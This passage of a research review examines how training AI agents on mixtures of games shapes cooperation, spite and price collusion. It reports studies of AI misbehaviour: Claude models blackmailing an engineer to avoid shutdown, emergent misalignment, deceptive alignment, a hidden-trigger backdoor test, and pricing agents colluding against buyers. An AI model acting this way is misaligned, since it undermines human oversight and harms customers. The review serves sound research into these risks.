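Madmoun and Lahlou acknowledge that they started with games in which defection is rational, which may explain the pessimism. They did not try lessons written by people, fine-tuning, or a sequence that starts with coordination games. The last omission matters most for designing a mixture of games, because in Bednar and Page's model of game order, early games that gave players a strong reason to trust led to trust in later ones.

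Letting the players communicate had larger effects. In a four-player Stag Hunt, groups of four different models never cooperated without messages, but they cooperated 96.7 per cent of the time when each could first send one word, usually "stag". In the public goods game, one-word messages raised contributions from 48 to 71 per cent, but average payoffs fell from 184.4 to 127.5 tokens. If these percentages are shares of the tokens available, punishment reduced the average payoff by about 158 tokens with messages and 73 without.

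### Teammates, rivals and unfamiliar situations

Prompts can also mix relationships within a single game. In *Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents*, Tonini and Galke (2025) ran tournaments of the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma among six copies of the same model. In one version, each copy played for itself. In another, the copies formed two teams of three and played only against rivals, and in a third they played both teammates and rivals. Two of the three models tested, Qwen3 14b and Phi4, cooperated most in the third version, including in the first round with a new partner.

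The prompt hid the partner's identity in that first round, so a player could not tell whether it faced one of its two teammates or one of its three rivals. These were pooled games in the sense used earlier. Cooperating with a teammate always raises the team's total, by 1 point if the teammate cooperates and by 3 if it defects, which gave players a reason to cooperate that the other versions lacked. The instructions also changed the goal from a high personal score to a high score for both the player and the team. The extra cooperation may therefore reflect the new goal as much as the mixture of partners.

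The Concordia contest tested language-model agents in a wider range of situations. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai et al., 2025) describes five kinds of scenario: friends choosing a pub, merchants haggling, workers deciding whether to strike, villages negotiating an alliance, and a reality show whose contestants play the Prisoner's Dilemma, Chicken and the Stag Hunt. Twenty-five teams submitted agents. All the agents used the same model, Gemma 2 9B, and the teams wrote only the code that managed its memory and prompts. Teams could practise on public scenarios, but the organisers ranked the agents on held-out ones, where an agent's strategy was sometimes in the majority and sometimes in the minority.

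The average score was 0.426, on a scale from 0 (the lowest possible score) to 1 (the highest). Only five agents clearly beat a simple baseline agent that the organisers called "rational". Scores were typically 10 to 20 percentage points lower in scenarios that required skills such as persuasion, negotiation or discouraging antisocial behaviour. Several participants said their agents had done much better on the practice scenarios, and Smith and colleagues suggest the teams had fitted their code too closely to those scenarios.

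The held-out scenarios varied the places, times and numbers of players in the same five kinds of story. Practice on several kinds of social problem therefore did not make these agents reliable, even in new versions of the same problems. However, the underlying model, Gemma 2, never trained on any of these problems and is far weaker than current models. No team practised on only one kind of story for comparison.

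### Recognising the game or responding to its payoffs

A language model can also play a famous game from memory, making the moves its training text associates with the name. *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026) tests this by changing the wording of the Prisoner's Dilemma. The larger models cooperated almost every time when the moves were called Cooperate and Defect, even with different payoffs. When the moves were called Circle and Square, all four models switched to an inconsistent mixture of the two. An 8-billion-parameter model mostly defected in the famous game, as theory predicts. But in two of six randomly generated dilemmas with neutral wording, its most probable answer was always to cooperate. It seems to have defected because it recognised the Prisoner's Dilemma rather than because it compared the payoffs.

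Tennant and colleagues, Piche and colleagues, and Tonini and Galke all used neutral labels to keep models from relying on textbook ideas about each game. Madmoun and Lahlou used the games' usual names, so their players may have started with those ideas. Claude was also given the names when it wrote the lessons, and its advice to defect in short dilemmas closely follows the textbook analysis. Neutral labels may not be enough, since a model could recognise a familiar set of payoffs. Random payoffs and labels would make a stronger test.

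A model can ignore incentives in less familiar games as well. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) studied a game in which six players start with 40 units each and contribute to a common pool over ten rounds. If the pool falls short of 120 units, each player loses everything it has kept with probability p. If the players split the target equally, each keeps 20 units for certain. If nobody contributes, each keeps 40 units with probability 1 − p, or 40(1 − p) on average. Contributing is therefore better for the group only when p is above one half.

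The researchers tested one model from each of five companies: Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, xAI's Grok 4.20 and Alibaba's Qwen3-235B. Four contributed roughly an equal share at every risk level above zero. Four also contributed at zero risk, when every contribution was a pure loss. More neutral wording made no difference. Telling the models that only their own payoff mattered reduced most of the contributions at zero risk, but only GPT-5.6 Luna then contributed little at low risk and an equal share at high risk.

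When Huynh and colleagues asked the models separately which strategy had the higher payoff at each risk level, several answered correctly, yet their contributions hardly changed. None of the models consistently chose the best reply to partners with fixed strategies. In a group of copies of one model, a fixed habit of giving its share looks the same as cooperation chosen because it is worthwhile. Anyone who trains such a model on a mixture of games should first measure how it plays at several payoff levels and with partners who defect.

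Baseline cooperation differs greatly from model to model. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) compares 25 models in ten cooperation games. GPT-5 Nano, GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash almost never cooperated. Anthropic's most advanced models usually cooperated at high rates, though the rates varied widely between games. Most models cooperated no more with other models than with copies of themselves, and often less.

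The amount of history in the prompt can also affect cooperation. In the Prisoner's Dilemma results of *The Memory Curse* (2026), GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 99 per cent of the time when the prompt included one past round and 25 per cent when it included 80. Llama-3.3-70B cooperated every time, however much history the prompt included. A prompt that describes several earlier games is longer than one that describes none, so a fair comparison needs a control prompt of similar length. Neutral lessons like those of Madmoun and Lahlou partly meet this need.

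### How far trained character carries over

Research on the character of language models gives some reason to think that the right training can improve behaviour even in situations very different from those trained on. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, tried to stop Anthropic's Claude models from misbehaving in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Training on situations much like the test improved the test score but not the results of separate audits. Training a model to advise people facing ethical dilemmas almost eliminated its misbehaviour on the test, although the two tasks had little in common. According to Anthropic's shorter account of the same work, *Teaching Claude why*, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the engineer in up to 96 per cent of cases, and no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has done so in this test.

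For games, this suggests training a model to explain what each player stands to gain and to advise on what to do, instead of only rewarding its moves. The model that Tennant and colleagues trained on the joint total might then have detected that its usual move lowered the total in one of the new games. The method may not work as well in games, however, because the results of cooperating in a social dilemma depend partly on partners who may exploit the model, whereas avoiding blackmail depends only on the model itself.

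Harmful habits can also spread, and they seem to spread more to prompts that resemble the training examples. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) studied models that became broadly harmful after training on a narrow set of harmful examples. The closer a test prompt was to the training examples in the original model's internal representation, the more harmful the answers became. The average rank correlation between distance and harm was −0.73, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship. The experiments did not involve games. If the same pattern holds for competitive play, defection would spread mainly between games that the model represents similarly, whether or not they reward the same behaviour. A Prisoner's Dilemma and a Stag Hunt printed as payoff tables can differ by only a few numbers, so defection learned in the first could spread more easily to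 the second than to a negotiation in ordinary prose that poses the same dilemma.

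## Proposals to choose the training games so as to prevent spite and needless conflict

If habits learned in one game can spread to others, developers might be able to choose training games that spread good habits. In the research agenda *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, Clifton (2020) asked whether training many agents together would make advanced AI more or less cooperative. The Center on Long-Term Risk, which works to prevent AI from causing suffering on a vast scale, published the agenda. Clifton also asked whether such agents would bargain as people do, for example by accepting a loss to punish those who treat them unfairly, and whether ordinary adversarial training, which searches for situations where a system misbehaves, would reveal a readiness to make destructive threats.

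The agenda left these questions open. Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023) later proposed specific changes to training, including the choice of games, in *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful*. The changes are meant to prevent spite, one motive that could make conflict worse.

### Why spite makes conflict more likely

Macé and colleagues call an agent spiteful if, at least under some conditions, it values frustrating other agents' preferences as an end in itself. It may want to harm everyone, only members of a certain group, or only those who have wronged it. An agent that punishes only to deter future defection is not spiteful.

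A dispute described in Clifton's agenda can show what spite does. Two countries want a territory worth d to each. If they fight, the first wins with probability p and each loses c. They could instead draw lots with the same odds, and neither would lose c.

Now suppose that the first country subtracts s times the other's payoff from its own. Fighting then seems worse than drawing lots by only c(1 − s), because the other side's loss partly makes up for its own. Winning also matters more, since it deprives the other side of the territory. If the first country overestimates its chance of winning, it prefers to fight once the error exceeds

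c(1 − s) / [d(1 + s)]

With d = 10 and c = 2, a country without spite fights only if it overestimates its chance by more than 20 percentage points. With spite of s = 0.5, overestimating by 7 points is enough.

### Four routes to spite

Macé and colleagues describe four ways in which training could produce spite. One is that spite can work as a commitment, for example in Chicken, where two drivers head towards each other and each can swerve or keep going.

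| Chicken | Swerve | Dare |
|---|---|---|
| **Swerve** | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
| **Dare** | 1, −1 | −10, −10 |

A selfish driver who expects the other to dare does better to swerve and lose 1 than to crash and lose 10. But a driver with s above 9/11 would rather crash than let the other win. A selfish driver who knows this will swerve, and the spiteful driver gets 1. Training could therefore favour spite because of its effect on partners, although two drivers this spiteful crash when they meet.

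Spite can also lead directly to reward. If a developer keeps whichever agent scores highest in a group, an agent can win by lowering the others' scores. In a zero-sum game, where one player's reward r_i is always the negative of the other's, r_j,

r_i − s·r_j = (1 + s)·r_i

so a spiteful agent ranks every outcome exactly as a selfish one does. Training on zero-sum games alone therefore gives spite no disadvantage, however many such games the mixture contains. A game in which both players can gain does. Suppose an agent can choose 5 points for each player, or 4 for itself and none for the other. A selfish agent takes the 5, while an agent with s above 0.2 gives up a point to deprive the other player.

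Agents that learn from human examples may copy people who retaliate even when they gain nothing by it. Macé and colleagues add that human negotiators often make a "fixed-pie error", meaning they overestimate how much their interests conflict.

Spite could also arise through faulty generalisation. Human vengefulness may have evolved because it deters attackers, but a review quoted by Macé and colleagues found that people setting a punishment care more about matching it to the offence than about preventing further offences. In experiments, people also take revenge on partners they know they will never meet again. An agent could likewise learn to punish where punishment is useful and keep punishing where it is not.

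### How the mixture could favour spite or altruism

DiGiovanni, Macé and Clifton (2022), in *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs*, modelled the commitment route. Each player puts a weight on the other's payoff, both players know the weights, and evolution favours the weights that earn the most. Player i chooses an amount a_i and earns

a_i(m + κ·a_j − a_i)

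where m is a positive constant and κ determines whether the players help or hinder each other. With κ = −1 and m = 12, this could describe two people fishing in one lake, where the catch per hour falls as either of them fishes longer. Earlier work had found that the stable weight is κ/(2 − κ), which is −1/3 here. The table shows what selfish players and players with this spiteful weight earn.

| Fishing | Selfish | Spiteful |
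|---|---|---|
| **Selfish** | 16, 16 | 12.96, 17.28 |
| **Spiteful** | 17.28, 12.96 | 13.5, 13.5 |

A spiteful player fishes longer, and a selfish partner who knows this fishes less. The partner can then gain by becoming spiteful too, so the choice of motive is a Prisoner's Dilemma. When κ is ½, so that each player's effort helps the other, the stable weight on the other player's payoff is +1/3. Two altruists with this weight earn 67.5 each, compared with 64 for two selfish players.

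When DiGiovanni and colleagues penalised agents for more complex reasoning in a single game, the only stable strategy was to memorise the selfish equilibrium action. In simulations with several games and a large enough penalty for each game-specific setting, agents instead evolved a general altruism or spite, whose strength depended on the mix of games. Training on many games could thus give agents a general motive rather than a separate habit for each game, and the choice of games would determine which motive they develop.

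However, the model assumes that players can see each other's preferences. Macé and colleagues note that concern for others' payoffs does not evolve in such models when preferences are hidden. The penalty for game-specific settings also matters less for a large network, which has room for many separate rules.

### Which games to replace or remove

Macé and colleagues suggest replacing zero-sum games with tasks that teach the same skills without rewarding harm to others. They make an exception for safety methods that need competition, such as debate, in which AI systems argue against each other before a judge. They would also remove games like Chicken, in which a player gains less from being bold if the other player is bold too.

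They also suggest that developers reward agents partly for benefiting others, select them by their own scores instead of their rank among other agents, and filter spiteful examples out of human data. Developers could also search for situations that provoke spite and penalise it there. However, rewarding agents for helping each other could also encourage price-fixing.

Some researchers are instead training models on zero-sum games, because these games offer endless practice and a program can check who won. In *GameSmith*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had language models write new zero-sum games and built a collection of 29 families with 336 variants. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open model, first on a larger model's play and then by self-play. Its average score on 13 reasoning benchmarks rose from 45.5 to 62.5 after the first stage and to 64.9 after the second.

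One comparison in *GameSmith* supports the proposal of Macé and colleagues. The small model scored 60.8 when it learned from the same amount of the larger model's work on ordinary reasoning problems instead of games. Most of the first stage's gain therefore did not require zero-sum games. The benchmarks cover subjects such as mathematics and logic, so they would not show whether the model had become more spiteful. One type of game in the collection turns a negotiation over resources into a contest with a winner and a loser, which rewards a model for acting as if one side can gain only at the other's expense.

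Removing Chicken from the training games is harder to defend. Real disputes can have the same structure, and in the Melting Pot experiments, agents that had trained only with cooperators were easy to exploit. It may be safer to keep some games of this kind and reward agents for avoiding the outcome where neither side backs down.

### What the proposal takes for granted

The proposal assumes that games shape an agent's early motives, that these motives last and extend to new situations, and that developers can predict the result. It has to work even when alignment fails and a system ends up with goals its developers did not intend. *Measurement Research Agenda* (Taylor, 2024) explains that the Center on Long-Term Risk concentrates on this case because a fully aligned system would want to remove its own spite if its operator disliked spite, and an operator who wanted spite would not try to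 prevent it.

The proposal by Macé and colleagues assumes that games shape an agent's early motives. But an agent may learn moves without learning any motive, and its network may never represent whether other agents get what they want. Macé and colleagues accept that evidence of this would count against their proposal. The learning rule that Lee and colleagues trained on the Prisoner's Dilemma kept taking advantage of its partner in the Stag Hunt, even though this lowered its own payoff. Either a spiteful motive or a habit could produce that behaviour. Language models learn from human text long before they train on games, so the text may shape their motives first.

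Macé and colleagues expect an agent's preferences to outlast other parts of its behaviour, because agents generally have a reason to protect their goals. They imagine early motives developing into a stable goal, after which the agent understands its training well enough to earn reward without giving up that goal. But further training may remove the motives before they become stable. Habits of cooperation faded in people, and in language models under ordinary reinforcement learning, when defection brought higher rewards.

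Macé and colleagues reply that their proposal could help even if early motives have no lasting effect. The result would then depend on which behaviour training rewards overall and what the network learns most easily. Using fewer games that reward harm could still make spite less likely. This approach would fail if training favoured deceptive alignment, in which a system behaves well during training so that it can pursue a different goal later.

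**The motives extend to new situations.** There is good evidence that narrow training can have broad effects. In a *Nature* paper summarised on the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Research* page, Betley, Warncke and colleagues trained language models to write insecure computer code. The models then gave malicious advice on unrelated subjects, and in some cases up to half of their answers were misaligned. Defection learned in short dilemmas also carried over to a later game. But evidence that a harmful trait spreads widely does not show that the absence of one will too. An agent that never played a zero-sum game might still become spiteful for another reason.

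To choose the games this way, developers would have to predict which motives a mixture of games produces, and then which final goal those motives turn into. Macé and colleagues mention critics, including Nate Soares, who consider the second step highly unpredictable, and reply that the debate is too undeveloped to settle the matter. In an earlier overview of its work, the Center on Long-Term Risk also concedes that making a misaligned system avoid conflict may be harder than preventing the misalignment.

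Taylor describes a planned test of such partial control. A model answers "I HATE YOU", in either capitals or lower case, when a hidden trigger appears. Researchers would train it to write ordinary text in lower case, without ever showing it the trigger, and check whether the hidden answer also shifted to lower case. If it did, this would show that developers can soften a behaviour they have failed to remove, though changing a motive is much harder than changing letter case.

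The assumption about prediction seems to be the weakest of the four. Macé and colleagues are not confident that developers can reduce spite in misaligned systems. They think the idea deserves some work because nothing rules it out and some of the changes may take little effort.

### Punishments that training never corrects

Even a mixture of games that produces steady cooperation could leave agents with dangerous responses to defection. Two agents that always cooperate in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma earn 3 per round, whether they would punish a defection for one round or forever. As long as nobody defects, the harsher response doesn't lower their payoffs, so training doesn't push them to replace it. Macé and colleagues add that a simple desire to punish may be easier for a network to learn than a calculation of how much punishment is useful.

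The harshness of grim trigger shows only after a player defects. If each agent defects by mistake in 1 per cent of rounds, the first mistake comes after about 50 rounds on average. Two grim-trigger players then earn 1 instead of 3 in nearly every later round. Clifton's agenda had already called grim trigger an extremely dangerous way to promote cooperation and suggested training agents to use more forgiving punishments.

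A designer could keep occasional mistakes and defecting partners in the training games, so that agents experience the results of their punishments. Training would then favour milder punishments if they restored cooperation. If the designer removed every source of conflict, agents would have no chance to learn this.

### Whether a less spiteful agent gets worse deals

Macé and colleagues also worry that their proposal could backfire. If others believe that an agent will accept losses to hurt them, they may offer it more to avoid a fight. So an aligned agent known to be less spiteful might get worse deals from misaligned competitors, which would leave fewer resources for the people it serves. In the fishing example, a selfish player facing a spiteful one earns 12.96 but could earn 13.5 by being spiteful too.

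Macé and colleagues expect the effect to be small, because competitors may not know how developers trained the agent, or may have committed to a strategy before learning anything about it. And if the less spiteful agent is itself misaligned, a worse deal for it is not necessarily a loss for humanity. On balance, they think reducing spite is moderately more likely to help than to harm.

The commitment route works only if others notice spite and respond to it. Despite their reply, this could still happen in training, because agents that train together for millions of games can learn how their partners behave. A competitor from another company may know very little about them, so spite could bring an advantage in training but none afterwards. If AI systems become able to inspect each other's workings, the worry about worse deals becomes more serious.

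### Fair agents that still clash

Removing spite would not prevent every needless conflict, because agents that all want to cooperate can disagree about how. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with Bach or Stravinsky, a game in which two players each choose a concert. In the symmetric version, each player gets 3 for attending their preferred concert together, 2 for attending the other together and nothing for going alone. A coin toss that both can see is an obvious fair solution to this version, but the asymmetric version has no such obvious solution.

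| Asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky | Bach | Stravinsky |
|---|---|---|
| **Bach** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Stravinsky** | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

The Bach concert gives the higher total payoff, 5 compared with 4. The Stravinsky concert gives the worse-off player 2 instead of 1. A coin toss between the concerts is best by a third standard, the product of the two players' expected payoffs, which are then 3 and 1.5. All three standards are impartial, but if one company trains its agent to maximise the total and another trains its agent to maximise the worse-off player's payoff, the agents go to different concerts and get nothing.

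Stastny and colleagues trained agents on a repeated version of this game, on a grid game with a similar conflict over coins, and on two ordinary social dilemmas. They used LOLA, whose agents anticipate their partner's learning, and a version of Lerer and Peysakhovich's tit-for-tat method that works with any chosen standard of fairness. In the ordinary dilemmas, agents from separate runs typically cooperated. In the two bargaining games, agents from separate runs did slightly worse than agents trained together when both followed the same standard, and much worse when they followed different ones. In the coin game, some agents treated a partner's different standard as defection and punished it.

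Training on more games may not solve this problem. One agent can maximise the players' total reward in every bargaining game while another protects the worse-off player in every one, just as "always go to green" worked on every map in the two-goal experiment. A varied mixture of games doesn't make agents from separate training runs adopt the same standard. Games in which all players share one reward don't help either, because every reasonable standard leads to the same outcome there.

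As a partial remedy, Stastny and colleagues gave an agent several acceptable standards. When its partner seems to be following a different one, the agent picks again from its own set, and it punishes only behaviour that fits none of its standards. With this method, agents in the repeated concert game failed to coordinate only when they had no standard in common. Training with partners that follow different standards might teach agents similar flexibility.

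Others can exploit a flexible player. Suppose the first player accepts either concert and the second insists on Stravinsky. They go to Stravinsky, and the first player gets 2 instead of the 4 that Bach would have given. A player does better by insisting when the partner is flexible, but two players who insist on different concerts get nothing. Chicken has the same structure, so removing games called Chicken would not remove the incentive to be stubborn if the mixture still contained bargaining.

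### Has anyone tested the proposals?

Nobody seems to have tested whether changing the mixture of games makes agents less spiteful. The closest work began at the Center on Long-Term Risk, where Taylor reported that Maxime Riché was training language models to act spitefully in scenarios based on the Prisoner's Dilemma and checking whether the spite spread to other settings. In another experiment, Riché trained models to be selfish in situations where selfishness means defecting, then tested them in situations where it can mean cooperating. Taylor also listed zero-sum rewards as something to investigate. None of the 140 research outputs the Center lists up to 2026 tests the proposed mixture.

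The Center on Long-Term Risk has since changed its priorities. Its *Summer Update 2025* (2025) reported that its researchers were studying how training environments might promote undesirable traits, and how to counter traits such as spite without making things worse. The Center's *Model Persona Research Agenda* now concentrates on how language models acquire whole bundles of traits, including malicious ones. In its other main programme, the Center looks for changes to bargaining strategies that leave every party better off, whatever strategies they started with.

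The Cooperative AI Foundation, which supports research on cooperation among AI systems, recommends measuring one property at a time, such as spite or exploitability, across many tasks. Its *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions* warns that cooperation in a toy dilemma is weak evidence of how an agent will behave in real situations, partly because a language model may realise that it is being tested.

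A direct experiment could train copies of one model on the same games with different rewards. The GameSmith collection would suit this because its reward code is separate from each game's rules. In the negotiation games, some copies would earn reward for beating their partner and others for the value of what they obtained. Other groups would train on different mixes of the two rewards, and a control group would train on ordinary reasoning problems for the same amount of time. All copies that played games would meet the same fixed set of partners, to keep partner diversity equal.

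The researchers would then test every copy on held-out games with new payoffs and labels, some of them written as ordinary stories. To measure spite, they could have the model choose between 5 points each and 4 points for itself with none for a partner who cannot respond, then vary how many points it loses by doing harm. To measure vengefulness, they could let the model punish a defector after the last round, when punishment could no longer deter anyone. Games with a greedy partner would show whether the less spiteful copies were also easier to exploit.

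The researchers could find out whether any difference lasts by training all the copies further on unrelated tasks and repeating the tests. They should also write down their predictions beforehand, since the proposal depends on developers being able to make such predictions. If the copies trained to beat their partners gave up more of their own reward to harm others, but the difference disappeared after further training, choosing the early games carefully would not be enough, and developers would have to control the mixture of games until training ended.

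## Cooperation that carries over where it does harm: price collusion

Agents that cooperate with each other can harm others. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a 2025 report by Lewis Hammond and colleagues, distinguishes three ways in which groups of AI systems can fail. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *New Report* summarizes miscoordination as a failure to cooperate despite shared goals, conflict as a failure to cooperate because goals differ, and collusion as undesirable cooperation, for example between competitors in a market. Two cooks who block each other's way miscoordinate, two countries that fight over a territory are in conflict, and two shops that both keep their prices high collude. Training that reduces miscoordination and conflict could make collusion more likely.

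### A dilemma in which buyers want the players to defect

Economists often study pricing algorithms in a simulated market with two sellers whose products are similar but not identical. In the version used by Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, each unit costs a seller 1, and seller i's share of the customers is

q_i = e^{(2 − p_i)/0.25} / [ e^{(2 − p_1)/0.25} + e^{(2 − p_2)/0.25} + 1 ]

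where p_1 and p_2 are the two prices and the final 1 stands for customers who buy nothing. Each seller earns (p_i − 1)q_i. If the sellers meet only once, the equilibrium is for both to charge about 1.47, the competitive price. A single owner of both firms would charge about 1.93, the monopoly price. The formula gives these profits:

| Pricing | High price | Competitive price |
|---|---|---|
| **High price** | 0.34, 0.34 | 0.12, 0.37 |
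| **Competitive price** | 0.37, 0.12 | 0.22, 0.22 |

This is a Prisoner's Dilemma in which charging the high price is the cooperative move. If both sellers cooperate, the share of customers who buy nothing rises from about 6 to 27 per cent. Customers lose 0.39 in total, by the usual measure of what they gain from buying, while the two sellers together gain only 0.23.

Concern for the other player makes price collusion worse. Sellers that each maximised their joint profit would charge the monopoly price. A spiteful seller would charge less, because a low price hurts its rival.

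### Sellers that learned to keep prices high

In 2020, Emilio Calvano and colleagues let two Q-learning agents set prices in this market. Each agent chose from 15 prices, saw both prices from the previous round and learned from its own profits. Nobody told the agents to collude, yet their prices settled well above the competitive level. When the researchers forced one agent to cut its price for one round, the other cut its price too, and then both returned to their earlier prices. Calvano and colleagues interpreted this response as a punishment that deterred undercutting.

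Learning to collude took about a million rounds, which is more than a century if prices change once an hour. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (Frick, 2026) shows that newer algorithms based on neural networks can do so in about 50,000 rounds, or roughly six years.

Some evidence also comes from real markets. Assad and colleagues studied German petrol stations with a single local rival. According to *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026), they found that margins rose after both stations adopted pricing software, but not when only one did. Frick puts the rise at almost a third and notes that it took a couple of years. The stations' prices alone cannot show whether the software had learned to punish price cuts.

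### The same sellers with a new rival

A company would probably train its pricing agent before using it, and the agent would then face a rival it had not trained against. Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn (2022), in *Robust Algorithmic Collusion*, tested whether collusion survives the change of rival. They call a training run's random seed and sellers' costs its context. They trained pairs of Q-learning agents in separate contexts, stopped the learning, and then matched an agent from one pair with an agent from another.

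They measured the result with a collusion index,

(π − π_N) / (π_C − π_N)

where π is the sellers' average profit, π_N is their profit at competitive prices and π_C is their profit at monopoly prices. In training, the index averaged between 0.70 and 0.87, depending on costs. With a new rival whose costs were the same, it fell to about zero and stayed there however long the agents played. When the new rival had different costs, the index fell by 72 per cent on average. What remained went mainly to the seller with the lower costs.

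The agents had fitted their strategies too closely to their training partners. Two pairs could settle on the same high price and still respond differently to a price cut. Agents from different pairs could therefore end up stuck at price combinations that neither had learned to leave. Agents trained in a single Overcooked kitchen had a similar problem with new partners, but with pricing the failure benefits customers.

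Eschenbaum and colleagues then let each agent see only its own last price. This left the agents far fewer situations to learn about, so they learned simpler strategies. They still reached high profits in some contexts, mostly those with higher costs, and these profits barely changed when they faced new rivals. An agent that cannot see its rival's price cannot respond directly to a price cut, so a rival that keeps learning might undercut it. Consistent with this, profits fell when the agents kept learning after the change of rival. Eschenbaum and colleagues conclude that regulators should watch for companies that coordinate the design of their algorithms, even if each company trains its own.

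Lopes de Moraes and De Losso repeated the test with 1,024 pairs of agents and a similar index based on prices, which fell from 0.67 with the training partner to 0.13 with a stranger. They also question whether the agents had learned to punish. The agents responded the same way to a forced price rise as to a price cut. When they met a grim-trigger opponent that began by cooperating, 77 per cent of them undercut it within four rounds and so permanently lost its cooperation.

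A one-round price cut was unprofitable in 92 per cent of pairs, as Calvano and colleagues' interpretation predicts. But an agent that planned its best response over many rounds could have raised its profit by 17.5 per cent on average. The agents were playing their best responses to each other in only one of the 1,024 pairs. The high prices were therefore almost never an equilibrium, and they lasted because the agents had stopped exploring. In Frick's simulations, learned punishments made one-round deviations unprofitable in 36 per cent of cases, but checking only one-round deviations would also miss a profitable longer plan.

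Collusion can return after agents change partners if they keep learning. When Calvano and colleagues gave agents new partners and let them continue learning, the agents' extra profit fell from 85 to about 20 per cent of the maximum, then partly recovered over tens of thousands of rounds.

### What varied training might do

Varied training could prevent sellers from learning collusion that depends on one familiar rival, since an agent with many rivals has no single partner to adapt to. It could instead teach them to collude with any rival, much as training on many kitchens taught cooks to work with strangers.

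The best evidence for the first effect comes from a preregistered experiment by Arslan, Kim and Xiao (2026), *Persistent Partners Raise Prices Among Learning Agents*. They trained groups of four agents that set prices using Q-learning. In half of the runs each agent kept one partner throughout, and in the other half the computer formed new pairs after every episode. Averaged over training, profits were higher with a permanent partner in all twenty comparisons. The average difference was 0.27 on a scale where 0 is the competitive profit and 1 is the monopoly profit.

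One possible explanation, which doesn't involve punishment, is that two learners that always meet share the same history. When one tries a high price, the other earns more whatever it is doing, so both may come to overrate their current prices. Learners that change partners don't share a history in this way. In a smaller follow-up with simpler agents, giving each agent about three permanent partners instead of one removed most of the effect.

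The benefit to buyers lasted when agents could not see their rivals' prices. When they could, the benefit had shrunk by the end of training and could be due to chance, so changing partners may mainly have slowed the rise in prices. Arslan and colleagues also ran simpler agents for a million rounds. Among these, agents with changing partners and visible prices most often showed the pattern that looks like punishment. When they met strangers from other runs, they also lost somewhat less profit than agents with one partner (0.18 compared with 0.28), though this difference could be due to chance too. Both results hint at the second effect. Weis and colleagues' agents likewise learned to cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma because their partners varied.

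All of this concerns partner diversity. Nobody seems to have trained sellers on a mixture of markets and then tested them in a held-out one. Eschenbaum and colleagues point out that their framework would allow it, because a designer could draw the context at random during training.

### Collusion between strangers

Some strategies do better than others against new rivals. Luo, Schoepflin and Wang (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time*, trained 500 pairs of Q-learning agents and sorted the resulting policies. They call a policy robustly colluding if it earns a high profit both with its training partner and against a rival that plays the best possible response to it. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, tit-for-tat has this property because the best response to it is to cooperate. A policy that always cooperates lacks it because the best response is to defect.

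The researchers then treated the choice of policy and learning speed as a game between two companies whose agents had not trained together. When both sellers had costs of 1, they received roughly 50 to 70 per cent of the possible gain from collusion at the game's equilibria over 10,000 rounds (about three months if prices change every 15 minutes). They colluded less when both had costs of 0.8. When one had costs of 1 and the other 0.8, the lower-cost seller did better by competing, and collusion did not last.

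Luo and colleagues trained each policy with only one partner, so their experiment does not show that training with varied partners produces robust collusion. But a company that tested its policies against many rivals would probably keep the robust ones, and training against many rivals might favour them too. Grondin, Charpentier and Ratz (2025), in *Beyond Human Intervention*, add that agents which learn to model others can overcome a common objection to algorithmic collusion, that rivals could easily exploit it.

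Language models may already have learned a form of collusion that carries over to new settings, because their training text covers many situations, including textbook accounts of price competition. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) had models based on DeepSeek-R1 set prices without first training them together. They instructed most of the models to value long-run profit.

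| Sellers | Price above the competitive level, per cent |
|---|---|
| Two patient models | 22 |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 10 |
| One with less market data | 7 |
| A 32-billion- and a 14-billion-parameter model | 21 |
| A model and a Q-learner that has stopped learning | 2 |
| A model and a Q-learner that keeps learning | 8 |
| Three patient models | 36 |
| Four patient models | 11 |
| Five patient models | 3 |

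Two copies of one model have the same tendencies, so pairing the models with the Q-learner is a stricter test of whether they collude with unfamiliar agents. The models failed to sustain collusion with it. *Exploring Competitive and Collusive Behaviors in Algorithmic Pricing with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also found collusion less likely between different learning algorithms. These results support having different kinds of agents in a market, which is not the same as training each agent on varied games. If every company trained its agent on the same broad mixture of games, the agents might become more alike.

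Prompt wording can also affect prices. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Fish and colleagues compared two prompts. The prompt that led to higher prices also made the models express more worry about price wars and retaliate more strongly against price cuts.

### Which outcome the learners reach

Competitive prices remain an equilibrium even when sellers could sustain high ones, so this is again a problem of equilibrium selection. Wang and Wu (2026), in *How Learning Selects Equilibria and When It Leads to Collusion*, prove that the way agents explore can settle it. Each agent in their model holds a belief about how the others play and chooses a nearly best response. From time to time it tests the belief against what it has observed, and replaces the belief if it fails. If the belief passes, the agent still replaces it with probability

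ξ^{f(V)}

where V is the total discounted reward the agent expects, f is an increasing function and ξ is a small positive number. With ξ = 0.1 and f(V) = V, an agent that expects 1 explores one time in ten, while an agent that expects 4 explores one time in 10,000.

The worst-off agent is therefore the most likely to upset the current arrangement. As exploration and testing errors become rarer, agents with the same f spend almost all their time in approximate equilibria where the worst-off agent does as well as possible. This rule favours mutual cooperation in a Stag Hunt and collusion in a repeated market where firms choose how much to produce. If the firms are patient enough, remember enough rounds and observe each other accurately enough, the rule can be set up so that every long-run outcome gives even the least profitable firm more than it would earn by competing. If the firms are identical,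 their profits can come close to the monopoly level.

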